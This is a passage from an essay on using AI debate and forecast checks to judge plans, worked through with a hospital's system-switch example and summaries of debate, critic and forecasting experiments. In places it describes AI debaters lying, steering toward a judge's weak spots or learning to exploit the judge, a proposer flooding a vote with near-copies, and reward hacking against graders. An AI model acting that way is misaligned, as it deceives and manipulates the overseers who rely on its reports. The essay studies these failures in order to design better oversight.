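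It can also make the numbers easier to interpret. In another of Hsee's experiments, students' preferences between two CD players reversed from one format to the other, but not when he told them the best and worst sound-quality ratings on the market. A judge of Plan B would similarly need to know how many errors other hospitals had during similar changes. The debaters would then have reason to argue over which hospitals to include, since a range of 2 to 12 errors makes Plan B look bad and a range of 10 to 90 makes it look excellent.

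Comparing plans isn't necessarily more reliable than judging each one alone, because it can draw attention to a difference that nobody would notice in daily use, such as a screen that loads a tenth of a second faster. Sunstein (2018) points out in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the experiments leave open whether either format is reliable. The hospital could use both formats and investigate any reversal, which would at least show that the format had affected the verdict.

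### Adding a plan that nobody wants

The list of options can change the result even when everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose five board members are choosing between Plans A and B. Three prefer B and two prefer A, so B wins. Someone then proposes Plan A-minus, the same weekend switch as Plan A but with fewer technicians. All five think it is worse than Plan A, but A's two supporters still prefer it to B. B's three supporters rank it last.

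If the board uses the Borda count, giving two points for a first place and one for a second, Plan A now gets seven points, B six and A-minus two. Plan A wins because A-minus was added, even though nobody prefers A-minus to A. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example about colours with the same arithmetic. Halpern and colleagues show that standard training on human feedback ranks answers as the Borda count would, at least with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each answer its own score. Gordienko and colleagues studied rankings of AI models by average rank and found that, in 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others. In one case, the new model was less accurate than all 15 already on the list.

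This is a particular risk when AI systems write the plans, because they can easily produce dozens of versions of the same idea. A proposer could surround its favourite plan with slightly worse copies. A maximal lottery resists this. Plan B still beats both A and A-minus by three votes to two, so the lottery chooses B with certainty.

Holding the debates one after another allows a different kind of manipulation. In the hospital's cycle, the plan that enters last always wins. If A and B go first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C go first, B wins and then loses to A. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the winner. To notice this, the hospital would need to compare every pair, which takes three comparisons for three plans but 4,950 for 100.

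The hospital could close the list before the debate and merge plans that are nearly the same. Closing the list would exclude improvements that critics suggest later. Merging requires somebody to decide which differences matter, which can be hard to tell in advance. For example, a plan that switches every ward except intensive care in one weekend looks like a copy of Plan A, but leaving out intensive care may be what makes it safe.

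## What a judge can check at the end of a dispute about a plan

Any dispute between debaters narrows to a leaf claim that the judge herself must settle, however the hospital sets up its comparison. In the dispute over the supplier's contract, she only had to check for a signature. The table traces four objections to Plan A, the weekend switch, to their leaf claims. Alice defends the plan and Bob attacks it.

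| Bob's objection | Alice's answer | Leaf claim |
|---|---|---|
| There won't be enough technicians | The supplier has promised fourteen | The signed order lists fourteen technicians on site |
| Intensive care will lose its medication charts | The charts will move across first | Intensive care will have every chart at 6 a.m. on Monday |
| Another hospital tried this and lost its charts for nine hours | That hospital is twice as large | Its failure is weak evidence about this hospital |
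| The hospital will have to cancel 300 appointments | The old system's failures are worse | Cancelling 300 appointments is a smaller harm than another month of failures |

The judge can settle the first claim today by reading the order, if both debaters mean the same thing by "on site". When Barnes and colleagues ran debates about physics puzzles, they found that a small claim tends to become ambiguous when it is cut out of a long argument. One debater used "the iceberg" in one step to mean the ice and its trapped air, and in another to mean only the ice. Alice could likewise count engineers who log in remotely as "on site" when the judge checks the order, but exclude them when she promises that somebody will be there to fix a broken printer. So the judge may need to read some of the earlier argument to understand even a claim about a document.

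Nobody can check the second claim before Monday, and then only if the hospital chooses Plan A. The judge can write down both debaters' probabilities and score them later, but she shouldn't just reward whoever came closer to the outcome. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gives the example of an event with a 98 percent chance of happening. A dishonest debater who puts it at 99.99 percent will come closer than an honest one 98 percent of the time. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the event happens and loses about 5.3 when it doesn't, so the honest debater scores higher on average. If the hospital turns the plan down, the judge can at best resample the disputed step, using a simulation or other people's forecasts.

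For the third claim, the judge can look up how large the other hospital is and what went wrong there, but she can't tell from those facts how much the difference in size matters. More cases can help. Suppose 40 hospitals have switched in one weekend, and 5 of the 20 largest lost their charts, as did 5 of the 20 smallest. Size then doesn't seem to make much difference, and Alice's answer is much weaker. Alice can point to another difference, such as how experienced the staff were, but 40 hospitals are too few to settle many questions of this kind. Eventually the judge has to rely on somebody's sense of which cases are alike.

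No document or later result could show that the judge was wrong about the fourth claim. The debaters can tell her what the harms involve, for instance that 12 of the 300 appointments are cancer checks. If the decision is hers, she can then apply her own weights. If the decision is the board's, she can report what it depends on.

The debaters influence whether the judge ends up with a claim she can check or a forecast. If the order had listed only six technicians, Alice could have replied that six would be enough, and the dispute would have ended in a forecast. A debater who is losing on the documents has an incentive to switch to a claim that nobody can look up. The judge can discourage this by asking each debater, before the debate starts, which documents would change their mind.

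### Twelve steps that may fail together

The claim about the other hospital is as fuzzy as Bowkis and colleagues' question about how much one experiment reveals. They call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't help.

Bowkis and colleagues also say that existing protocols can't combine uncertain findings that depend on one another, a second problem that would remain even if the judge got every part right. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if the parts are true. Suppose instead that an AI system writes ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model is safe. If the papers are independent, together they make the risk look very low. But if all ten rest on one doubtful theory of how AI models behave, the risk is much higher.

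A judge can correctly estimate the chance that each step of a plan will succeed and still not know how likely the whole plan is to work, because that also depends on whether the steps tend to fail together. Suppose Plan A needs twelve steps to succeed, and each has a probability of 0.95. If the steps are independent, the plan works with probability 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. If one shared cause decides all twelve, such as whether the new software runs at all, the plan works 95 percent of the time. If a flu outbreak with a 3 percent chance would stop all twelve steps, and unrelated mishaps account for the rest of each step's risk, the plan works about 76 percent of the time.

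Bob and Alice can argue about shared causes too, but they may not find them all. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of findings can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so checking pairs isn't enough. For example, with only two teams of technicians, any two of three wards might be able to switch at the same hour, but not all three. To have fewer findings to combine, the judge could ask an adviser to pick the few that matter most, but then she would have to trust the adviser's choice.

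Bowkis and colleagues think splitting a task can still help. For that, the parts must be easier to judge than the whole, and how much easier depends on how the judge uses them. Suppose she would judge Plan A as a whole correctly 70 percent of the time and any one step correctly 95 percent of the time. If she judged all twelve steps and her mistakes were independent, she would get every step right only 54 percent of the time. In a debate she judges just one step, so her accuracy would be 95 percent if the step were picked at random. But the debaters pick it, and a dishonest debater who knows which steps she judges badly will steer the debate towards them. So splitting helps most when the judge is reliable even on the step where she is weakest.

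### The prover and the estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater, the estimator, states probabilities for all the parts of the prover's argument at once. It is meant for tangled arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error that came from its definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

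1. Alice claims that Plan A will work, and Bob gives a probability that it will.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits her claim into sub-claims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims, which implies a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference, and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
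5. Alice picks one sub-claim to dig into, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the leaf claim, the judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new probability.

As the estimator, Bob only has to be honest about how unsure he is, whereas in the original game he had to choose where to attack. Suppose ten similar hospitals have tried Alice's twelve-step plan and all of them lost their charts. Bob then has good reason to think that one of the steps will fail, but neither debater knows which. If he had to name one, he would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. As the estimator, he can say that exactly one step will fail and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives the plan no chance of working and each step an 11/12 probability of holding. If Alice picks a step and says that 11/12 is too low, she gains 1/12 when the step holds, which happens eleven times out of twelve, and loses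 11/12 when it fails, so on average she gains nothing.

Suppose that all twelve steps will hold and Alice knows it, but Bob dishonestly gives the plan a probability of 0.5. When Alice splits the claim into steps, Bob can admit that every step will hold. His two answers then differ by 0.5, and Alice is rewarded for the difference. He can instead stay consistent by giving each step a 1/24 chance of being the only one to fail. These chances still add up to 0.5, but he is off by only 1/24 on any one step, so Alice gains much less when the judge confirms the step she picked. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in every round. If the last round has a weight of 1 and the one before it has a weight of 1/12, Alice gains 1/24 either way.

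How fast the stakes must rise depends on stability. A split has stability parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The corrected definition uses each sub-claim's overall probability of error, regardless of whether the others are wrong. When ρ is low, small chances of error in the sub-claims can't add up to a large chance of error in the conclusion.

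The theorem gives two guarantees. The depth d is the number of times the debaters split a claim before they reach the judge.

- Completeness: if Alice knows the answer to every sub-claim and her splits have stability parameter ρ, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: whatever Alice does, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to that same amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. It needs only moderately more computation than hers.

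An Alice who always lies therefore earns at most η on average, even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can work through them. Stability is needed only to ensure that an honest Alice can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the right arrangement because, without stability, the protocol rejects good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. It builds the strategy through a series of corrections that each require the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds something similar. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt, which trained small language models on questions about long passages, with stronger models as the judge. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, even though the training compared them directly with the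 judge's answers. The prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the judge's verdicts on leaf claims were noisy. The result shows that a guarantee about ideal play doesn't by itself provide a training method, but Guan and Hou don't think it refutes the theory. The main model had only one billion parameters, though two larger ones, the biggest with eight billion, did no better.

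### One split into twelve, or four halvings

If Plan A works only when all twelve steps hold, its stability parameter is 12. Bob's trick with the 1/24 chances shows why, since twelve errors of that size add up to 0.5. Splitting the plan once into twelve steps gives a depth of 1, so the theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/12², or 1/144.

She could instead split the plan in half, claiming that the first six steps will hold and that the last six will, and keep halving from there. Each conclusion depends on only two sub-claims, so ρ is 2. Four rounds are enough, because they can cover up to sixteen steps. The guaranteed payoff rises to 1/2⁵, or 1/32.

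This comparison overstates the benefit of halving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ^d, which is 12 for the single split and 16 for the halvings. Halving spreads the plan's fragility over four rounds but doesn't remove it. Its advantage is that Bob has much less to compute. He must give a probability for every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims in a split, and there are 4,096 combinations for twelve sub-claims but only four for two. The theorem's limit on the computation he needs includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a split. That factor is about 825 billion for twelve sub-claims and 128 for two.

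The hospital can remove the fragility only by changing the plan. Suppose printed charts and spare technicians let Plan A survive any two failures. If all twelve steps will hold, changing the verdict now takes three errors at once, so ρ falls from 12 to 4 and the guaranteed payoff for a single split rises to 1/16.

Bob gives a probability for every combination, so he can also say that the twelve steps will succeed or fail together. This answers only part of the objection about correlated findings, because the theorem assumes that every sub-claim has a definite yes or no answer and that a fixed rule turns those answers into the conclusion. Bob's probabilities express his uncertainty about those answers. A delivery with a 95 percent chance of arriving has no such answer on the day the hospital decides, so applying the theorem requires treating the judgement oracle's reply as the truth. There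 is also no fixed rule for how much one hospital's failure should lower the odds for another.

Completeness also requires Alice to know the answer to every sub-claim, which people defending plans seldom do. Even when she does, the judge may have to be extremely precise. In one of the honest arguments Barnes and Christiano mapped out for their physics puzzles, the debaters' widest disagreement over any leaf claim was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

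### Plans that are nearly equal

Comparisons between plans can be unstable too. Suppose 100 considerations bear on the choice between Plan A and Plan B, and each adds $10,000 to the value of the plan it favours. The table shows the stability parameter for the claim that Plan B is better.

| Considerations favouring Plan B | Plan B's advantage | Stability parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | $500,000 | 3 |
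| 60 of 100 | $200,000 | 6 |
| 52 of 100 | $40,000 | 26 |
| 51 of 100 | $20,000 | 51 |

In the last row, a mistake about any one of the 51 considerations would produce a tie. Bob can therefore defeat the claim by doubting each of them very slightly, and Alice has almost nothing to gain by defending it. But the hospital loses only $20,000 if it picks the wrong plan. When many small considerations decide between two plans, the verdicts that are hardest to defend also matter least.

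The hospital can use this by having the debaters argue about a more tolerant question, whether Plan B is less than $200,000 worse than Plan A. With 52 considerations in Plan B's favour, it would take twelve mistakes instead of two to change the answer, and the stability parameter would drop from 26 to about 4.3. Plan A would pass the same test, but it would take only eight mistakes to change that answer, so the stability parameter would be 6. The judge would learn what she needs to know, that either plan is acceptable.

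This doesn't work when the plans are close only on average. Suppose Plan A is $1 million better than Plan B if the new software can handle forty wards at once and $1 million worse if it can't, and the odds are even. The plans look equal, but finding out whether the software can handle the load before choosing would be worth $500,000 on average. The verdict depends on a single claim, so its stability parameter is 1, the best possible. But stability only limits how errors add up, so the right choice still depends on whether the judge can settle that claim.

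The protocol may reject a good plan because it has many necessary steps. Plan A, for example, might be far better than its rivals and still have a stability parameter of 12. If the protocol rejects a correct answer to a research question, researchers can leave the question open. But if it rejects Plan A, a hospital whose old system is failing must choose another plan or keep that system. Rejecting a plan therefore isn't always the safe choice for the hospital, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol "errs on the side of safety" in these cases.

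### Checking forecasts against each other

Before any outcome is known, the judge can at least check whether a debater's forecasts agree with one another. Suppose Alice gives Plan A a 60 percent chance of success and, when the judge asks separately, a 60 percent chance of failure. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the plan succeeds and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whether the plan succeeded or failed. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. The judge can check for one without knowing anything about hospitals, even in forecasts about plans that the hospital will reject.

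*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) turns this idea into a test with ten rules. It measures each violation by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Under one rule, the chance of two things both happening can't exceed the chance of either one. Under another, it must equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

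These rules let Bob question Alice about how the twelve steps depend on one another. If she gives each step a probability of 0.95, the chance that all twelve hold must lie between 0.40, when no two failures ever coincide, and 0.95. A claim of 0.97 is wrong however the plan turns out. A claim of 0.94 is possible, but it implies that the steps nearly always fail together. Bob can test this by asking how likely the printers are to work if the delivery is late. All twelve steps hold 94 percent of the time and the printers work 95 percent of the time, which leaves at most one percentage point for cases where the printers work but the delivery is late. Since the delivery is late 5 percent of the time, Alice can't answer more than 20 percent without contradicting herself. If she answers 20 percent, she has to explain why a late delivery would make the printers so likely to fail.

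Paleka and colleagues found that violations of the rule about conditional chances were among the best predictors of forecasting error. Across the AI forecasters they tested, the correlation between the two was 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Violations of the simpler rule, that the chances of success and failure must add up to one, predicted error much less well. The correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where forecasters who broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

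Those models are now old, and later results are mixed. Most of the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) correctly handled simple relations between questions, such as events that exclude each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which used a more comprehensive measure, found that consistency still varied considerably among recently released models. It also found signs that a model may be more consistent when it considers related events together. A judge should therefore ask Alice about all twelve steps at once to get good forecasts, but put the questions to separate copies of her to look for inconsistencies.

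Passing the checks proves much less than failing them, since a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of the ten rules. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. Developers can also train for consistency directly, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which this worked. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tries to impose consistency without making forecasts less accurate. The more developers train for consistency, the less a judge can infer from it about whether the forecaster knows anything. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose the checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail, which would suit a critic like Bob. But if Alice overestimates ward managers' diligence to the same degree in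 every answer, Bob won't find a contradiction.

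## What experiments show about judging answers and judging plans

Somebody has to compare Alice's forecasts with the truth to catch an error that she makes in every one. Researchers who study debate usually choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often a judge is right with and without a debate. Far fewer studies ask people or AI models to judge plans and then carry the plans out.

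### Debates with an answer key

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people, most of them competitive debaters, argued about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. The questions came from a reading test, and the judge chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, marked as genuine. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent of the time after a consultancy. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, judges did equally well in both formats.

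Other researchers used AI models as the debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, while Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. So some of the early success may have come from debaters fetching evidence for the judge. Such help would let a hospital board find the supplier's order for technicians, but debaters can't fetch next Monday's medication charts because those charts don't exist yet.

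The reading test removes all four differences between plans and answers. The experimenters know the correct answer, nobody's values affect which answer is correct, being better than the alternative doesn't make an answer correct, and a line in the story can settle a dispute.

### Critics for code and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model decides whether the solution is correct, and developers could use its verdict as a reward in training. The comparison condition has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a correct solution passes a set of tests, and 120 visual puzzles, where a correct solution matches a hidden grid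 exactly.

The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last column shows how often, in a review of correct verdicts, the judge reached the verdict through its own reasoning.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without and with the critic |
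|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero.

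In the three successful pairs, the critic told good solutions from bad ones better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6 percent of verdicts in these pairs.

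Both conditions are harder to meet with plans. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through it. If a critic says that ward managers will stop the daily check in month four, the judge has no way to test the objection and must treat it as testimony, even if she is willing to test it. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to measure whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate, but that measurement needs an answer key too. They hope debate will eventually work for long plans, but say that their experiments don't test this.

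They also didn't train any model on the judge's verdicts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites two 2026 experiments that did train models with debate. In one, accuracy at mathematics rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models did less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what their developers wanted) than under ordinary training with AI feedback.

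### People and AI models as judges

The same paper reports a comparison of human and AI judges. The experimenters wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human participants joined debates, consultancies or group discussions. About half of them began with a false belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

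People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so the final gap of about nine points is a fairer measure of what debate added than the rise of sixteen. With fewer than a hundred people in each group, that gap could also be chance. An accuracy of 57.6 percent is not much better than a coin toss, although relying on the more confident judges could improve it. Of all judges who had read a debate, alone or before a group discussion, 61 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

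Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When the experimenters weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further, which was about 62 percent in that case.

AI judges started with much higher accuracy because they already knew many of the facts. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop might be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. All of these models are weaker than the best current ones.

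Deliberation among AI judges could do harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 percent of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. A hospital that asked either kind of panel to choose a plan would see the judges converge, but without an answer key it couldn't tell whether they had converged on the better plan.

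Like the reading test, the statement pairs involve no unseen outcomes, value conflicts or rankings between options. But the debaters had no certified quotations to show, so the judges often had to decide which claim to believe, as a board must when two advisers disagree about ward managers.

### When the judge knows what the model recommends

A board will usually hear which plan the AI recommends before it hears any criticism. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested judges in roughly this position. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, one of which was known to be correct. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time but not always. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four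 questions.

People were right 71 percent of the time after talking to the model, but would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had always accepted its answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. This group was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who read both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong, because they moved less towards its answer, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate overall, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better). Reading both sides seems to have made people more sceptical of the model but not much better at telling when it was wrong.

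In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Doing more research isn't enough to catch errors if people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer.

Debate has led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that, among people who already held views on disputed factual claims, final judgements had a correlation with the truth of 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after consultancy. When the adviser agreed with what people already believed, their accuracy hardly changed, rising from 60.0 to 61.3 percent.

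Recchia and colleagues had set their model's accuracy at 75 percent, so they could show that participants would have done better by simply agreeing with it. The hospital's board doesn't know how often its AI is right about plans, so it can't tell whether its scrutiny makes decisions better or worse than deferring to the AI would.

### Ideas that researchers carried out

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared judgements of plans with what happened when people followed them. The plans were ideas for research on language models, 24 written by an AI agent and 19 by human experts. Expert reviewers had already rated the ideas without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

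The experimenters then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers named the topics they preferred, but the experimenters assigned the ideas at random. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method. 58 reviewers rated the finished papers and code, again without knowing who had proposed each idea. The table shows average ratings out of ten.

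| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas were rated higher than the others on every measure before the projects, but lower on all of them afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' ratings clearly fell more. An idea's rating before the project was mostly a poor guide to its rating afterwards.

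A laboratory that trusted the first ratings and tried only the AI ideas would have ended up with projects rated 3.4 and nothing to compare them with. Because the ideas to try were chosen at random, people also carried out the human ideas that this laboratory would have rejected, and those projects averaged 4.0.

A hospital group could use the same method to test a judge. Say that 200 wards each need a new routine for handing over patients between shifts, and for each ward the judge predicts which of two routines will work better. A coin toss then decides which routine the ward gets, so about 100 wards get the routine she chose and 100 get the one she rejected. If the routine works in 70 of the first group and 55 of the second, the routines she chose have a success rate about 15 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The test doesn't show how the other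 routine would have worked in any one ward, but it does show how rejected routines do on average, which the hospitals wouldn't find out if they always followed the judge.

Si and colleagues used reviewers' opinions as the final result, so the study still depends partly on human judgement. But reviewers of a finished project can read the results of its experiments, and they noticed weaknesses that earlier reviewers had missed. The hospital's equivalent would be to ask the nurses again after a year with the new system.

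### Pairs in which both ideas were tried

Random assignment gives averages, but researchers who try two rival plans under the same conditions can see which was better in each case. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected such pairs from published papers. For example, a pair might be two techniques for getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The task is to read descriptions of both and predict which did better on most of the paper's tests. Both ideas come from the same paper because different papers may test ideas in different ways.

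Groups of five experts voted on 45 of these pairs and were right 48.9 percent of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search for related papers was right on 64.4 percent of the same pairs and 77 percent of the full set of 1,585. Without this training, leading models of the time did no better than chance. The trained system was also right 63.6 percent of the time on ideas from unpublished projects, which it can't have read about.

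GPT-4.1 picked the winning idea 77 percent of the time when the researchers trained it only on which idea had won, but 48 percent of the time when they trained it to write out its reasoning first. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's reasoning was often unsound, so better models might not show the same drop. But in this experiment the best forecaster gave no reasons, so a debate judge would have had nothing to check.

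These pairs give plans something close to an answer key. The forecaster has to compare two options and predict results it hasn't seen, which are two of the difficulties of judging plans. But counting tests removes any conflict of values, just as the hospital would remove it by ignoring how much safer, cheaper or faster a plan was. Published papers also leave out many ideas that failed completely, so the losing ideas are probably better than the plans a hospital rejects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its pairs from public leaderboards and trains much smaller models on the same task.

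### Plans that nobody carried out

It is much easier to reward an AI system for plans that look good than for plans that work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used one model to extract a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with ten requirements for a good plan. A second model wrote plans without access to the requirements. A frozen copy of the second model, taken before training, graded the plans against them.

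For 100 research goals in machine learning, twenty-five experts compared plans the model wrote before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70 percent of comparisons and expected them to lead to better results in 73 percent. But they judged the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36 percent.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, which Goel and colleagues list as a limitation. The experts forecast better results, but this kind of judgement proved unreliable when researchers carried out the AI ideas and their effectiveness ratings dropped by nearly two points. The comparison isn't exact, because here an AI model wrote both plans, so an expert's bias towards AI plans might cancel out. However, training pushes a model towards whatever its grader scores highly. After about 120 steps, the original grader's scores kept rising but a stronger grader's scores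 no longer rose with them, partly because the plans were filling up with superfluous detail. The researchers therefore used a version from step 100. A hospital could use a stronger grader in the same way, but only the results of carrying out the plans would show when that grader was overrating them too.

*AdvPlan-Bench* (Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues, 2026) tests plans against an opponent in 150 invented scenarios, including evacuations and military operations. The opponent looks for a response to the plan, and a simple simulation determines which side wins. The original plan won 90 percent of the time against a single random response, and 82 percent of the time when the opponent could pick the best of eight. A plan can therefore look safer than it is if its critic considers only one objection.

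The researchers also had several AI roles propose plans, criticise them and revise the two best. Revision reduced the pressure the plans faced from the opponent by only 0.003, on a scale where the average was about 0.6, and the true effect could be zero. A fixed formula rates every plan by its effectiveness, cost and risk, so the benchmark fixes in advance what a board would argue about. Kapanova and colleagues say the benchmark provides no evidence about real-world decisions.

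### Devil's advocates in human groups

Management researchers were comparing ways to criticise plans decades before anyone proposed AI debate. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes the expert approach, in which managers decide based on analyses and proposals from their staff. This resembles consultancy. In devil's advocacy, a critic attacks the proposal without having to offer an alternative, as in Drexler's scheme. In dialectical inquiry, a second group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two groups debate.

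Much of the early research asked people to predict a quantity from several clues, a task with a right answer. Schweiger and a co-author warned in 1984 that the results were unclear and that the order in which people heard the two sides might have affected them. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan instead had groups write plans for a company described in a case study. Some groups used devil's advocacy, some used dialectical inquiry, and some worked towards consensus.

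Later studies by the same researchers favour dissent. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both outperformed consensus among middle managers. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with the average quality of what its members had recommended alone. Only the groups that used one of the two forms of dissent improved on that average. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't.

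Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, point out that judges scored the assumptions and plans in the 1986 study, and that the field as a whole had rarely measured what plans achieved. So the experiments show only that dissent leads to plans that judges rate more highly. The research ideas that looked best before anyone tried them are a reason not to assume that highly rated plans also work better.

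Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a computer simulation of a business, using sixteen groups of students and eight groups of managers. Groups that used dialectical inquiry budgeted more for factories and research than the other groups. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of better long-term planning. But spending is part of a plan rather than a result of it, and they didn't report whether these companies made more money, although they noted that simulations make such data easy to get. They also suggested having each subgroup argue for the other's plan, to make the debate less partisan.

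*Uncovering hidden profiles* used a different task, in which each group member knows only some of the relevant facts and the group can identify the known best option only by putting them together. Groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups that discussed the matter freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which might make the chosen solution harder to carry out. For example, an angry argument about Plan B could make the plan work less well, because the people who lost the argument may be the ones entering everything twice. Debates about fixed answers don't have this problem, since the supplier's contract stays the same however angrily people argue about it.

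### The missing experiment

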